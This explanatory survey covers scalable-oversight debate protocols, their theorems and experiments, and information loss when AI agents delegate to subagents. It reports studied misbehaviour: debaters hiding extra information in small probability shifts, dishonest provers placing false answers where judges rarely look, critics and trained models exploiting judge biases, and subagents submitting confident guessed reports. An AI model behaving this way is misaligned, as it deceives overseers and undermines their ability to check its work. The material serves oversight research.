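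The number of judgements can be large even if it doesn't grow with T. With K = 1, the published protocol has the judge sample the disputed step 192 × 150² × ln 100 times, or about 20 million. Constants in proofs of this kind are often far larger than necessary, and a practical version could probably use many fewer samples. But the theorem doesn't show that one person's opinion of one step is enough when people disagree.

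The main drawback is that the defender must write out the full argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain in their later work that, for a large code change, the defender would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. The judge still reads very little, but the defender has to write all of it and the challenger has to check all of it. For Bun's port, the defender would have to justify a million lines, including the deletion of expired tokens. This kind of debate can't confirm a correct answer if the AI system reached it in a way that it can't spell out in steps people can judge.

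The theorems also assume that the debaters can predict human judgements very accurately, and that those judgements are right, at least on average. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when people are consistently wrong about some questions. In that case, a challenger gains nothing by pointing to a false step, because the judge will accept the step anyway.

A judge can reach a correct verdict and still receive biased information. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) analysed the 2023 protocol mathematically in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* and found that a defender can shift its probability estimates slightly without losing. With K = 1, the judge accepts any estimate within about 0.17 percentage points of the measured figure. These small shifts can carry information the judge never asked for, and the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Holland and colleagues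 propose checking for shifts that persist over many rounds, which limits this particular strategy but gives the judge more work.

Later protocols again split claims round by round, so nobody has to write out the full argument. They guard against obfuscation by rejecting arguments that are too fragile.

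## Debate rules that reject fragile arguments

A challenger that can tell a number has factors, but not where they are, loses a recursive debate because it has to commit to one interval. Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and Irving announced in *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), lets the challenger give probabilities instead. One AI system, the prover, answers a question and splits its answer into subclaims. The other, the estimator, assigns each subclaim a probability of being true. The prover then picks a subclaim to pursue and bets that the estimator's probability is too high or too low.

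### Betting against the estimator

In the July 2026 version by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a debate with d levels of splitting goes as follows.

1. The prover answers yes or no. The estimator gives the probability that the right answer is yes. A random draw with that probability produces a yes or a no, and the prover earns a small reward if it matches the prover's answer.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's latest probability is too low, about right or too high, and splits the claim into q subclaims.
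3. The estimator gives a probability to every possible combination of true and false subclaims. Another random draw picks one combination, and the aggregation rule turns it into a result for the claim, 1 for true or 0 for false. If the prover said "too low", it earns the result minus the earlier probability. If it said "too high", it earns the opposite amount. The estimator loses whatever the prover earns.
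4. The prover picks one subclaim, and the debate returns to step 2 with the estimator's probability for that subclaim.
5. At a leaf, a fresh copy of the prover that hasn't seen the debate supplies the evidence, and a person's judgement replaces the random draw.

The stakes grow by a factor of ρ at every level. With ρ = 4 and three levels, the first reward is worth 1/256, the three rounds of splitting are worth up to 1/64, 1/16 and 1/4, and the human judgement is worth up to 1.

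Suppose the prover claims that RSA-2048 is prime. Both systems can run the remainder test, so the estimator gives "prime" a probability of 0 and the prover misses the first reward. The prover objects that 0 is too low, splits the possible factors into ten intervals, and claims that none of the intervals contains a factor. The estimator replies that exactly one of these ten subclaims is false, and that each is equally likely to be the false one. Every draw therefore contains a false subclaim, which makes "prime" false every time. This matches the estimator's original probability of 0, so the prover earns nothing.

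Each interval now has a 90% probability of containing no factor. Suppose the prover picks one, claims that 90% is too low, and a person can settle the question. The prover gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, so on average it gains nothing. Splitting the intervals further doesn't help, because the estimator can divide the probability of a factor among the smaller intervals in the same way.

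A prover that secretly knew the factor could gain here by choosing the bad interval and saying that 90% is too high. The proof rules this out by letting the estimator use the prover's abilities and do some extra computation, so the estimator can work out anything the prover can about where the flaw is.

### When the honest prover wins

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees:

- Completeness: if the prover can correctly answer every subclaim in its tree, and every split is stable, it can earn at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average, whatever the estimator does.
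- Soundness: for any prover, some estimator can hold its average earnings to at most P/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η, where P is the share of questions the prover answers correctly and η is a margin that shrinks as the estimator gets more computation.

With ρ = 4 and d = 3, a prover that is always right can get a reward of 1/256, and one that is right 80% of the time can get at most 0.8/256 plus the margin. If the margin is 1% of 1/256 and both systems play close to their best, the prover will answer more than 95% of questions correctly. An overseer could then tell from the prover's average reward whether training had worked, if the estimator was playing well. The guarantee covers the average over many questions, so the judge can still be wrong about a particular one.

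The rising stakes stop the estimator from denying every claim. If it gives a true claim a probability of 0, it avoids losing 1/256 at the start. But it must then either keep lying until a person judges the leaf, or tell the truth and contradict its earlier estimate. An honest prover gains in both cases, and the estimator's expected loss is at least 1/64.

This works only if the split is stable, meaning that its sensitivity is no higher than the ρ used to set the stakes. Suppose a true claim has 20 subclaims that must all hold. The estimator gives the claim a probability of 0, and its estimates imply that exactly one subclaim is false, with each equally likely to be the false one. Each subclaim then gets a probability of 95%, which is only 0.05 too low, so the honest prover can't recover its loss even with stakes four times as high.

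The estimator gave the same kind of answer in the RSA-2048 debate, where it was right. If nobody can locate a flaw, the rules provide no way to distinguish a true argument of this form from a false one, so both lose. The overseer could accept the true argument by setting ρ to 20, but with three levels this would cut the honest prover's reward to 1/160,000.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the practical effect with a large code change. Finding a bug by reading code is hard, but it is often possible to say where bugs are likely and ask for tests. An estimator who can't point to a bug can still give the prover's claims low probabilities until the tests cover the code well. For Bun's port, the prover might log in and try the token after it expires, count the tokens stored after a day, and compare both results with the old program's. A claim supported by many such tests can still hold if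 one of them is mistaken, but a claim that all of a thousand deletions survived the port fails if it is wrong about any one of them.

### What the July 2026 version corrected

The main theorem in an earlier preprint contained an error because of how the preprint defined stability. The last three authors, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, found and fixed it. The old definition limited changes in conditional probabilities (the probability of one subclaim given the answers to others), while the new one limits changes in marginal probabilities (the probability of each subclaim taken alone).

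In the example of the 21 drug studies, suppose all 14 studies said to support the drug really do. An estimator can still claim a 17.5% chance that exactly four of the 14 are wrong, with every group of four equally likely. Each study then has only a 5% chance of being wrong, but the majority has a 17.5% chance of failing. If the same doubts about each study were independent, the majority would fail less than 0.5% of the time.

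A limit on conditional probabilities rules out this sort of coordinated doubt, because anyone who learned that three of the studies were wrong would know that a fourth was too. But the debate passes only the chosen subclaim's marginal probability to the next round, so the prover could be rewarded for an error of only 5 points. The corrected condition must hold even when the doubts are coordinated, so fewer arguments are likely to meet it.

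### The price of an estimator

The soundness proof needs an estimator whose size grows in proportion to

q × 2³𐞥 × n × d² / η²

where n is the length of the question. The factor 2³𐞥 means eight times the work for every extra subclaim. It comes from the estimator having to give a probability to each of the 2𐞥 combinations of answers. For q = 5, q × 2³𐞥 is about 160,000, for q = 10 it is about 11 billion, and for a survey of 99 papers it has 92 digits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore treat q as a small constant. A real model might describe its uncertainty more compactly, but the theorem doesn't cover that.

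The margin also has to be well below 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ to reveal a dishonest prover, so with ρ = 4 each extra level multiplies the computation required by at least 16.

The proof also doesn't show how to find the estimator. Its procedure starts with equal probabilities for every combination and corrects them whenever the prover could tell, on average over many questions, that they differ from the truth. Each correction brings the estimates closer to the truth, so the corrections end after a limited number of steps, leaving the prover no profitable bets. But each correction requires the true answers, which nobody has, so although the theorem shows that a good enough estimator exists, training would have to find it some other way.

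Because the right estimator depends on the prover, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the estimator several times for each update of the prover. They also note that the estimator never has to argue for its doubts, so the person at the leaf doesn't see the reasons on both sides, which the original form of debate would show them.

### Drawing a subclaim at random

Li and colleagues found simpler rules for the same class of problems. The defender splits the claim and gives an answer to each subclaim, and the aggregation rule must turn those answers into the defender's original claim. The challenger then has two options:

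- It can show that the split has a sensitivity above the agreed limit ρ, in which case the defender loses immediately.
- Otherwise, it draws one subclaim at random, using the weights that define ρ, and the defender has to split that one next.

After d levels, a person judges the leaf. The defender wins if its answer matches the person's and loses if it doesn't.

The challenger doesn't need to know which subclaims are false. If a claim is false and its split has passed the sensitivity test, the draw has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false subclaim. If that happens, the debate continues with another false claim, and the same limit applies at the next level. Multiplying over d levels gives

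P(catching a lie) ≥ (1/ρ) × (1/ρ) × … × (1/ρ) = ρ⁻ᵈ

Suppose every claim in a three-level tree holds if most of its 99 subclaims are true, and two thirds of them are said to be true, so that ρ is about 4. The tree has 99³ = 970,299 leaves. One debate has at least a 1 in 64 (4³) chance of exposing a false claim, so an overseer who runs 191 debates and judges one leaf in each has a 95% chance of exposing it. If every claim instead needed all 99 subclaims to be true, ρ would be 99 and the overseer would need about 2.9 million debates, so reading every leaf would be less work.

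An honest defender who can split the problem with low sensitivity, and answer every subclaim it proposes, wins every debate. A single loss therefore proves that either the claim is false or the defender argued badly. Unlike in prover-estimator debate, this guarantee applies to each question separately, and the challenger's best strategy is the same whatever the defender does. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable.

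That guarantee assumes that people never misjudge a leaf. If they independently misjudge 5% of leaves, an honest defender will almost certainly lose at least one of 191 debates. The overseer would then have to compare how often defenders lose, which would be 5% of debates for an honest defender and could be as little as 6.4% for a dishonest one. Telling these rates apart with 95% reliability would take about 2,900 debates. Having several people judge each leaf would help, but only with mistakes they don't share.

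The guarantee also requires every split to be complete. If the decisive question is missing, as it was from GPT-5-mini's gardening questions, no amount of sampling will find a false leaf. To deal with this, Li and colleagues assume that a person can easily check whether a split is valid, and that the rules can reject splits that are hard to check. Xu and colleagues' experiment suggests that people would need a lot of help checking splits.

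### Why cleverer sampling can't do much better

Li and colleagues proved that no method can manage with far fewer than ρᵈ human judgements, even if the overseer has an honest challenger, the whole visible tree and unlimited conversation with the defender. In their proof, the overseer can ask for only m human judgements on leaves, and each leaf contains a different question.

However the overseer chooses those leaves, some set of leaf answers would reverse the conclusion if they were false, and the overseer has at most an m/ρᵈ chance of checking any of them. A dishonest defender can put its false answers there, and the false tree will look exactly like a true one unless the overseer checks one of them. To be right 95% of the time on both true and false trees, the overseer therefore needs at least 0.9 × ρᵈ judgements, which is 58 when ρ = 4 and d = 3. The 191 debates above use about three times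 as many.

The proof assumes that human judgement is a black box, so the overseer can learn what a person would say about a leaf only by asking. In other areas of computer science, checkers can use much stronger methods when they can look inside the procedure that produces the answers. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could do the same with human judgement, which would mean something like reading its code. A weaker assumption might be enough. If people's answers to related questions followed a known pattern, for instance, the overseer could learn about many leaves from one judgement. Nobody has yet designed a debate protocol that uses such a pattern.

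### What else the judge learns

These results concern whether the verdict is correct. Holland and colleagues object that a debater who has to reach the right verdict may still choose what else the judge learns. In their example, the debate is about whether a bridge is unsafe, and the debater can use several kinds of evidence to prove that it is. By choosing evidence that points to neglected maintenance, the debater can also lead the judge to blame somebody for the damage, although nobody asked about the cause and the challenger had no reason to dispute it.

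Their mathematical result covers the slight shifts in probability estimates described earlier that a defender can get away with in the 2023 protocol. In the simplest case (K = 1), shifts of less than 0.04 percentage points hardly affect the defender's chance of winning.

A proposed check for persistent shifts would let the challenger object to a drift in the defender's estimates. The judge would then average the signed differences between those estimates and human judgements over the last N rounds, and reject the argument if the average were too far from zero. The permitted average is inversely proportional to the square root of N. For a window of 100 rounds, it is about 0.017 points, a tenth of the limit for a single estimate. With this window, a defender who shifts every estimate by at least 0.067 points in the same direction wins less than 1% of the time, while a defender who gives unshifted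 estimates on a true claim wins at least 60% of the time.

Smaller shifts can still pass the check. A defender could probably also avoid it by shifting up then down to signal one fact and down then up to signal the other, since both patterns average to zero. The extra protection also means more work for the judge, because checking a window of 100 rounds at full precision could take a hundred times as many human judgements as checking one round.

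The leak that Holland and colleagues measure is slow. If the shifts are small enough to be safe and the steps are close to coin tosses, conveying one yes-or-no fact would take on the order of a million rounds. The bridge example is more worrying in practice because a few well-chosen sentences could give the judge the same impression. Averaging numerical estimates doesn't constrain which evidence is chosen.

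The two newer protocols both let the prover or defender choose how to split a claim, though Holland and colleagues don't analyse them. In prover-estimator debate, the prover also chooses which branch the person sees. Brown-Cohen and colleagues themselves list information hidden in subclaims as a problem for future protocols to solve.

### Experiments with ordinary debate

Most experiments test a simpler arrangement with no tree, in which two systems argue about a whole answer and a judge decides. They usually compare this with consultancy, where one system argues for an answer without an opponent.

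Debate's advantage over consultancy depends on what the judge can see. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested debates about stories that the debaters could read and the judge couldn't. As Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) recount in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, debate can beat consultancy in such tests because the debaters show the judge relevant passages, and the advantage shrinks when the judge can read the story too. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) found smaller gains over consultancy on mathematics, programming and logic tasks in which the judge saw the whole problem.

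Consultancy can also be a weak baseline. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that these experiments made the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time. Elasky and colleagues avoided this by letting one model propose its own answer and a second model agree or disagree with it. A weaker judge, who could see the problem and the answer, then decided whether the answer was correct. The table shows how much the second model improved the judge's score, which gives equal weight to correct and incorrect answers. Newer models have since surpassed all the models tested.

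| Debating model | Judge | Task | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic puzzles | +14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic puzzles | +15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points |

In the first three pairs, judges endorsed wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often. In the last two, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong, and the judges tended to summarise its objections without checking them. This may explain the difference, but five pairs are too few to confirm it. Almost all of the gain came from the critic's first message, so the experiment provides little evidence about the value of narrowing a dispute over several rounds.

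Debate has also helped human judges, but not enough for an overseer to rely on them. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people about little-known scientific developments and chose the participants so that about half started with a false general belief about the topic. The share who picked the correct one of two statements rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Debate corrected some false beliefs, but accuracy was still only 7.6 percentage points better than guessing. Consultancy didn't help. Combining several people's answers in a confidence-weighted vote raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

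In the same study, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

Style can move human judges even when the evidence stays the same. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches to use more words, professional jargon, logical fallacies or a framing that relied on first impressions. This moved people's verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points (95% range 2.9 to 14.2), whether that side was right or wrong. A typical rewrite would probably have a smaller effect, because the researchers kept only those that had changed the verdict of at least one of six AI judges. But an AI system trained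 to win debates would go through a similar selection, with far more attempts.

Judging a single narrow claim might leave less room for rhetoric, which is why *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) asks judges to rule on only one specific claim. Liu and colleagues' participants judged whole cases, so their result can't show whether recursive debate would reduce the effect.

### Training with a critic

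In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether debate still works in training once the systems have learned to win. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems and kept the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite unchanged as the judge (both models date from 2025). Without a critic, the model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell.

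In the debate version, the same model also played a critic that received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. It also stayed near its peak as training continued, which matters more than the two-point gain because an overseer who doesn't have the correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

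The critic could exploit the judge too. In early trials its critiques grew longer, and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long answers. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 150 words, which also kept the critic from explaining subtle errors properly. They think this kind of exploitation will probably happen by default if nothing restricts the players. They discuss a similar study by Wells and colleagues (2026) in which accuracy also rose, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

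Kenton and colleagues also found that the model learned to exploit a weaker judge faster, and that lengthening the debate with an extra round, in which the model answered the critic, made up for this. But the model replied to the critique as a whole, and nobody split the solution into smaller claims.

### Trials with recursive splitting

There is much less evidence on recursive debate. The trials with human debaters that Barnes and Christiano describe produced no win rates.

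Guan and Hou (2026) ran the most direct recent test in *When Debate Fails*, training language models to play prover-estimator debate. The models settled on strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses, or on a stalemate in which the debate conveyed no useful information, instead of learning to give honest answers and sensible probabilities. Guan and Hou conclude that even when a game rewards honesty at its equilibrium, ordinary training may never reach that equilibrium.

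This shows that the near-optimal estimator assumed by Brown-Cohen and colleagues' theorem is hard to obtain in practice, but it doesn't contradict the theorem. The paper appeared in June 2026, a month before the corrected version of the protocol, but the correction concerns which arguments an honest prover can win with and doesn't make a good estimator easier to train.

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) describes another way reasonable-looking incentives can fail, using a theoretical model in which a proposer offers answers and a responder disputes them. Suppose the responder trains to lose as few debates as possible in the worst case. In that case the proposer is always right, so every strategy loses every debate, even saying nothing. All strategies therefore score equally well, and the responder has no reason to learn to find errors. In one of its examples, the paper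 gets better results by training for low regret, which compares the responder's losses with those of the best strategy it could have used.

Some AI tools already use shallow trees of arguments for other purposes. *ART* (2026) checks claims with a tree of supporting and attacking arguments and stops at two levels, partly to save computation. *Tree-of-Concerns* (2026) looks for weaknesses that a scientific paper doesn't mention. Five AI sceptics each raise a concern, an AI advocate for the paper's authors replies, and a moderator decides whether to follow up with a narrower concern. It stops after one follow-up because going deeper found few additional weaknesses and many more false ones. This limit may not carry over to oversight, because the task is to list concerns rather than settle a dispute. Nobody seems to have tried Li and colleagues' protocol with people or AI models, or measured how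 often a real question can be split with a sensitivity as low as 4 at every level.

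## What is lost when one agent delegates to another

When an orchestrator delegates to subagents, it decides what to tell each one, each subagent decides what to report back, and the person overseeing them usually reads only the orchestrator's account of those reports. Unlike in a debate, no rules determine what each system has to disclose, and no opponent has a reason to point out what is missing.

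### A hand-off, step by step

Suppose the reviewer of Bun's port asks Claude Code whether the new program still deletes expired login tokens, and Claude delegates the check. The steps below follow Anthropic's documentation as of November 2026, but the messages are invented.

1. The orchestrator writes a brief: "Compare the old and new session files and report any deletion that is missing."
2. A subagent starts in a fresh context. It receives the brief, its own standing instructions, and usually the project's instruction files and a snapshot of the code repository's state. It does not receive the reviewer's question, the earlier conversation or the contents of files the orchestrator has already read.
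3. The subagent searches, opens files and reasons about them. All of this stays in its own context.
4. It returns one final report: "No deletions are missing."
5. The orchestrator reads the report and writes its own answer to the reviewer.

The report is correct. The deletion is still in the new file, inside an assertion that the released program leaves out. But the report doesn't answer the reviewer's question about what the program does, because the brief was to check whether two files match.

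Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, a guide for programmers who build their own agents, advises including in the brief any file paths, error messages or decisions that the subagent needs. In Claude Code, the orchestrator writes the brief, even when the user picks the subagent by name.

Much of this loss is deliberate. OpenAI's *Subagents* (May 2026), which explains the same feature in the coding agent Codex, recommends that subagents return summaries instead of raw output. Logs, search results and error messages would otherwise bury the useful information in the main conversation, and models become less reliable as such material piles up. A person reading the conversation would also struggle to find the useful information.

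A fork, a subagent that starts with a copy of the conversation, would have had the reviewer's original question. Forking prevents information from being lost when the task is delegated, but information can still be lost when the subagent reports back.

The losses can add up when subagents start their own subagents, by default up to three layers below the main conversation. A detail found at the bottom layer then reaches the person only if four summaries include it, one from each layer and one from the orchestrator. If each summary kept the detail 80% of the time (an invented figure), it would reach the person 41% of the time.

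### What the person at the screen sees

When Claude Code delegates a task, the conversation shows a line with the subagent's name and a few words about the task. A panel below lists the subagents that are running. When a subagent finishes successfully, its row disappears immediately, but the user can still open its transcript from a task list for 30 seconds. After that, the user has to open the stored transcript file, which Claude Code deletes after 30 days by default.

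Codex gives the user more control over when delegation happens. According to OpenAI's setup guide *Subagents* (June 2026), Codex starts subagents only when the user asks for them, and by default those subagents can't start others. Codex waits for all the results and gives one combined answer. The user can switch to any subagent's thread and read it.

The user also sees part of the work when a subagent requests permission. Both products show which subagent is asking, and Codex lets the user open that subagent's thread before deciding. But these requests concern actions, such as running a command, so a subagent that reads the wrong file and draws the wrong conclusion may never need to ask.

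The software also passes on some failures. If a server error ends a subagent's run, or the subagent reaches its turn limit, Claude Code tells the orchestrator and includes any partial output it can. For large batches of similar tasks, Codex can produce a table with a status and an error message for each task, so a missing report is easy to spot. These features don't catch a subagent that can't open a web page, guesses the answer and writes a confident report, because its run ends normally. Claude Code scans reports for text that looks like an instruction to the orchestrator, but it doesn't check whether they are true.

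### A test with easy questions

*Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) measured how much accuracy is lost in such hand-offs. It used tasks that should be easy to split. Each prompt asked for up to five separate facts of one kind: the release years of books, the ages at which people won a Nobel Prize, countries' economic growth rates, or the launch years of products. The subtasks were therefore obvious, and no answer depended on another.

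They compared four setups:

- No tools: one model answers from memory.
- Single agent: one model searches the web and answers.
- Forced delegation: an orchestrator that can't search has to give each question to a subagent that can.
- Optional delegation: the orchestrator may also answer from memory.

The orchestrator and its subagents were always copies of the same model. The four models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-30B, all from 2025 and since surpassed. Some questions were about facts from before the models' training cutoff (the date their training data ends), and others were about facts from 2025 and 2026. The table shows accuracy averaged across the models and the four kinds of question.

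| Setup | Facts before the cutoff | Facts after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | 53% | 1% |
| Single agent | 77% | 75% |
| Optional delegation | 74% | 64% |
| Forced delegation | 77% | 66% |

Forced delegation made no difference on average for older facts, but it lowered performance by nine percentage points for recent ones. A lack of searches can't explain the drop, since the limits allowed the delegated setups up to twice as many searches in total as the single agent.

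The effect of forced delegation varied widely between models. It did worse than the single agent in 21 of the 32 combinations of model, question type and period, better in ten and equally well in one. GPT-5 lost the most, falling from 89% to 35% on recent growth rates and from 91% to 60% on recent books. These two results account for about 60% of the net loss on recent facts, and the average loss in the other 14 combinations on recent facts was about four points. Qwen, the weakest model when working alone, did better with forced delegation in six of its eight combinations, by up to 25 points, perhaps because a small model copes better with one question at a time.

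Letting the orchestrator choose when to delegate didn't help. It answered 21% of the items from memory, and some of those answers were wrong. For one 2018 novel, gpt-oss gave the year as 2021 from memory but found the right year when it had to delegate.

Delegation can probably do more for long jobs than the experiment shows. Its main purpose is to keep a long task from filling one agent's context, and looking up four or five facts seldom fills it.

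### Wrong guesses in the brief

Orchestrators often added details to their briefs. GPT-5 did this most, specifying whether the title was a book, a film or something else in up to 98% of its briefs about older books. When delegation was forced, these additions were right 93% of the time for older books but only 6% of the time for books from 2026. When GPT-5 searched as a single agent and added such a detail to its first query, it was right 63% of the time for the 2026 books.

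For example, one prompt included *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez. GPT-5 wrote a brief asking a subagent for the release year of the Lord Huron song with the same title. The subagent correctly reported 2015, which was the wrong answer for the user. Checking the subagent's work against its brief, as in contract-first decomposition, would not have caught the error.

GPT-5 also mistook *The Calamity Club*, another 2026 novel, for a film. This time the subagent's search results showed the right book three times, but the subagent had instructions to find a film. It guessed 1913, and the orchestrator passed that guess on as the answer.

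In the experiment by Radhakrishnan and colleagues, separate contexts partly protected a model from a user's wrong suggestion. In these examples, though, the wrong suggestion was in the brief, and the subagent didn't have the original question to compare it with. A single agent can make the same wrong guess, but it still has the user's question and its earlier search results in its context when it answers.

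The wording of the task probably contributed. The user's prompt asked for the "release year" of each title in a list without saying the titles were books. A single agent that discovers the first title is a new novel can infer that the others may be too, but a subagent with only one title can't. The researchers also told orchestrators, but not single agents, to make each subtask self-contained, which may have encouraged the orchestrators to fill in details.

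Banning the orchestrator from adding details to the brief would also exclude helpful ones. In one case it correctly named Kristen Ashley as the author of *Sebring*, which helped the subagent find the right book. It would be safer to send the user's exact words with the brief and label any added detail as a guess, though Stojanovska and colleagues did not test this.

### Failed searches that the orchestrator doesn't hear about

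Subagents often tried to open web pages that blocked them. In one case, an orchestrator told a subagent to get growth figures from the World Bank's website, which blocked it. The subagent's report didn't mention this, so the orchestrator sent more requests that failed for the same reason. A single agent would have seen the error and could have tried another source.

When a page blocked access, single agents got about 73% of the affected items right, compared with 54% for forced delegation and 52% for optional delegation. The gap was smaller when a page opened but had no readable content, with accuracies of 60%, 50% and 45% respectively. These comparisons aren't controlled. Subagents encountered blocked pages more often, and the affected items may have been harder in one setup than in another. Stojanovska and colleagues say only that the missing error reports may contribute to the lower accuracy.

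They tested an obvious fix on the economic questions about 2025, telling subagents to report the address of any page that failed to open.

| Model and setup | Before | With error reports | Single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, forced delegation | 35% | 44% | 89% |
| GPT-5, optional delegation | 43% | 51% | 89% |
| gpt-oss, forced delegation | 73% | 64% | 77% |
| gpt-oss, optional delegation | 70% | 62% | 77% |

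GPT-5 recovered about a sixth of what it had lost, while gpt-oss got worse. Both changes could be due to chance, since the original scores have a margin of error of seven to ten points either way. Even if the gain is real, knowing that a page was blocked wasn't enough to bring GPT-5 back to the level of a single agent.

The researchers also told agents not to repeat a search with the same words in a different order, but this second fix did no better. The share of repeated searches fell from 19.4% to 17.7% for Qwen but rose from 4.4% to 6.6% for GPT-5.

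Giving the orchestrator every subagent's full trace would keep the errors visible, but Stojanovska and colleagues point out that it would also bring back the long context that delegation is meant to avoid. As a compromise, each report could include a short list of the sources that the subagent opened and the ones that failed, much as subtasks in *HTN-Orchestrate* return a status and references to evidence. The weak results above suggest that orchestrators would also need training to act on such a list.

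### Correct reports that the orchestrator rejects

An orchestrator can also disregard information it receives. In one case, a subagent correctly reported that *A Gathering of Shadows* came out in 2016. The orchestrator wrote "Subagent is wrong" in its reasoning, having recalled the year as 2022.

Orchestrators challenged only 0.2% to 0.3% of correct reports, far too few to explain a nine-point loss. They challenged about 3% of all reports, so most of the reports they challenged seem to have been wrong. Telling orchestrators to trust subagents would therefore probably do more harm than good.

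More often, orchestrators sent out a task again after receiving a correct answer. They did this for 6.4% of correct reports on older facts and 8.8% on recent ones. GPT-5 did it for up to 54% of the tasks on older growth rates. Asking twice can be a sensible check, but it takes time and money, and a second copy of the same model working from the same faulty brief may well repeat the first one's mistake.

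An orchestrator could judge reports better if it saw the evidence for them. For example, a link to the publisher's page would give it something to weigh against its own memory, which "2016" alone does not.

### Tasks that gain from more agents and tasks that lose

Looking up separate facts is only one kind of work. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams on six sets of tasks. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic (eight on two of the sets) and five ways of organising the work, which made 260 configurations in all. Besides the single agent, there were four kinds of team:

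- Independent agents work separately, and the system joins their answers together without comparing them.
- In a centralised team, an orchestrator hands out the work over several rounds and checks the results.
- In a decentralised team, the agents discuss the task with each other.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator and also lets agents talk to each other.

Kim and colleagues gave teams and single agents the same tools and matched their reasoning budgets, so a team couldn't score higher just by doing more work. The table gives average success rates from their 2026 revision. The last column shows the relative change in success rate from the single agent to the worst and best kinds of team.

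| Tasks | Single agent | Centralised team | Worst and best team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +57% to +81% |
| Searching the web | 31.8% | 31.9% | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | −11% to +6% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 50.6% | −15% to −2% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 27.8% | −19% to +2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | −70% to −39% |

On average, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents, but the results ranged from an 81% gain to a 70% loss, so the average is not very informative.

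The financial tasks divide naturally into parts. One agent can study regulation and news, another a company's official filings, and a third the effects on the company's business. An orchestrator can then combine their findings. A single agent with the same budget covered less material.

The Minecraft tasks, by contrast, are short sequences in which each step depends on the one before. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team had one agent research the recipe, a second check the inventory and a third do the crafting. Looking up the recipe takes one step, and every agent could already see the inventory, so the team used its budget on messages about work that didn't need to be delegated.

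Kim and colleagues also report that adding agents tends not to help once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. If that is right, teams will become less useful on any given task as models improve. The evidence for an exact threshold is weak, however. The study used only six sets of tasks, two of them with just 20 tasks each, and the effect is no longer statistically significant once they account for correlation between results on the same set. All the AI models tested date from 2025 or earlier.

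### What the seventeenfold figure means

Kim and colleagues report that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times in centralised teams. The 17.2 figure cannot mean that independent agents give 17 times as many wrong answers as a single agent, because single agents already failed at 53% of the tasks and even twice that rate would exceed 100%.

The figure is a trace-level measure. Kim and colleagues estimate it from the text in the agents' traces, and it reflects how much extra work results from failures of coordination. They also define a task-level measure, which compares how often teams and single agents fail:

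task-level amplification = (share of tasks the team fails) / (share of tasks the single agent fails)

They put this at about 1.1 to 1.3. The table sets the trace-level figures beside failure rates calculated from the paper's average success rates.

| Organisation | Trace-level amplification | Tasks failed | Compared with a single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 53.4% | 1.00 |
| Independent | 17.2 | 63.0% | 1.18 |
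| Decentralised | 7.8 | 52.3% | 0.98 |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 54.8% | 1.03 |
| Centralised | 4.4 | 53.7% | 1.01 |

These ratios are slightly lower than the paper's range, perhaps because Kim and colleagues averaged differently. Either way, leaving out the checks raises the failure rate by about a fifth. The trace-level figure also didn't predict success in their statistical model once they accounted for other features of the teams, such as efficiency.

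Central checking seems to help with lost context. Kim and colleagues found that agents failed to use facts that they or others had already established at a rate of 8.3% in centralised teams, 24.1% for independent agents and between 15.8% and 25.2% for single agents. This is more encouraging than the results on web searches, where the orchestrator mostly passed on what it received. An orchestrator that compares reports over several rounds can notice when one agent has overlooked what another found, but it can't notice a fact that no report mentions.

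### When the subagent is weaker than the orchestrator

Orchestrators often delegate to less capable models because these are faster and cheaper. Anthropic recommends subagents partly for this reason. For many users who run Claude Code on Fable, Anthropic's strongest public model, the built-in subagent that searches code runs on the less capable Opus. The task list shows which model each subagent is using.

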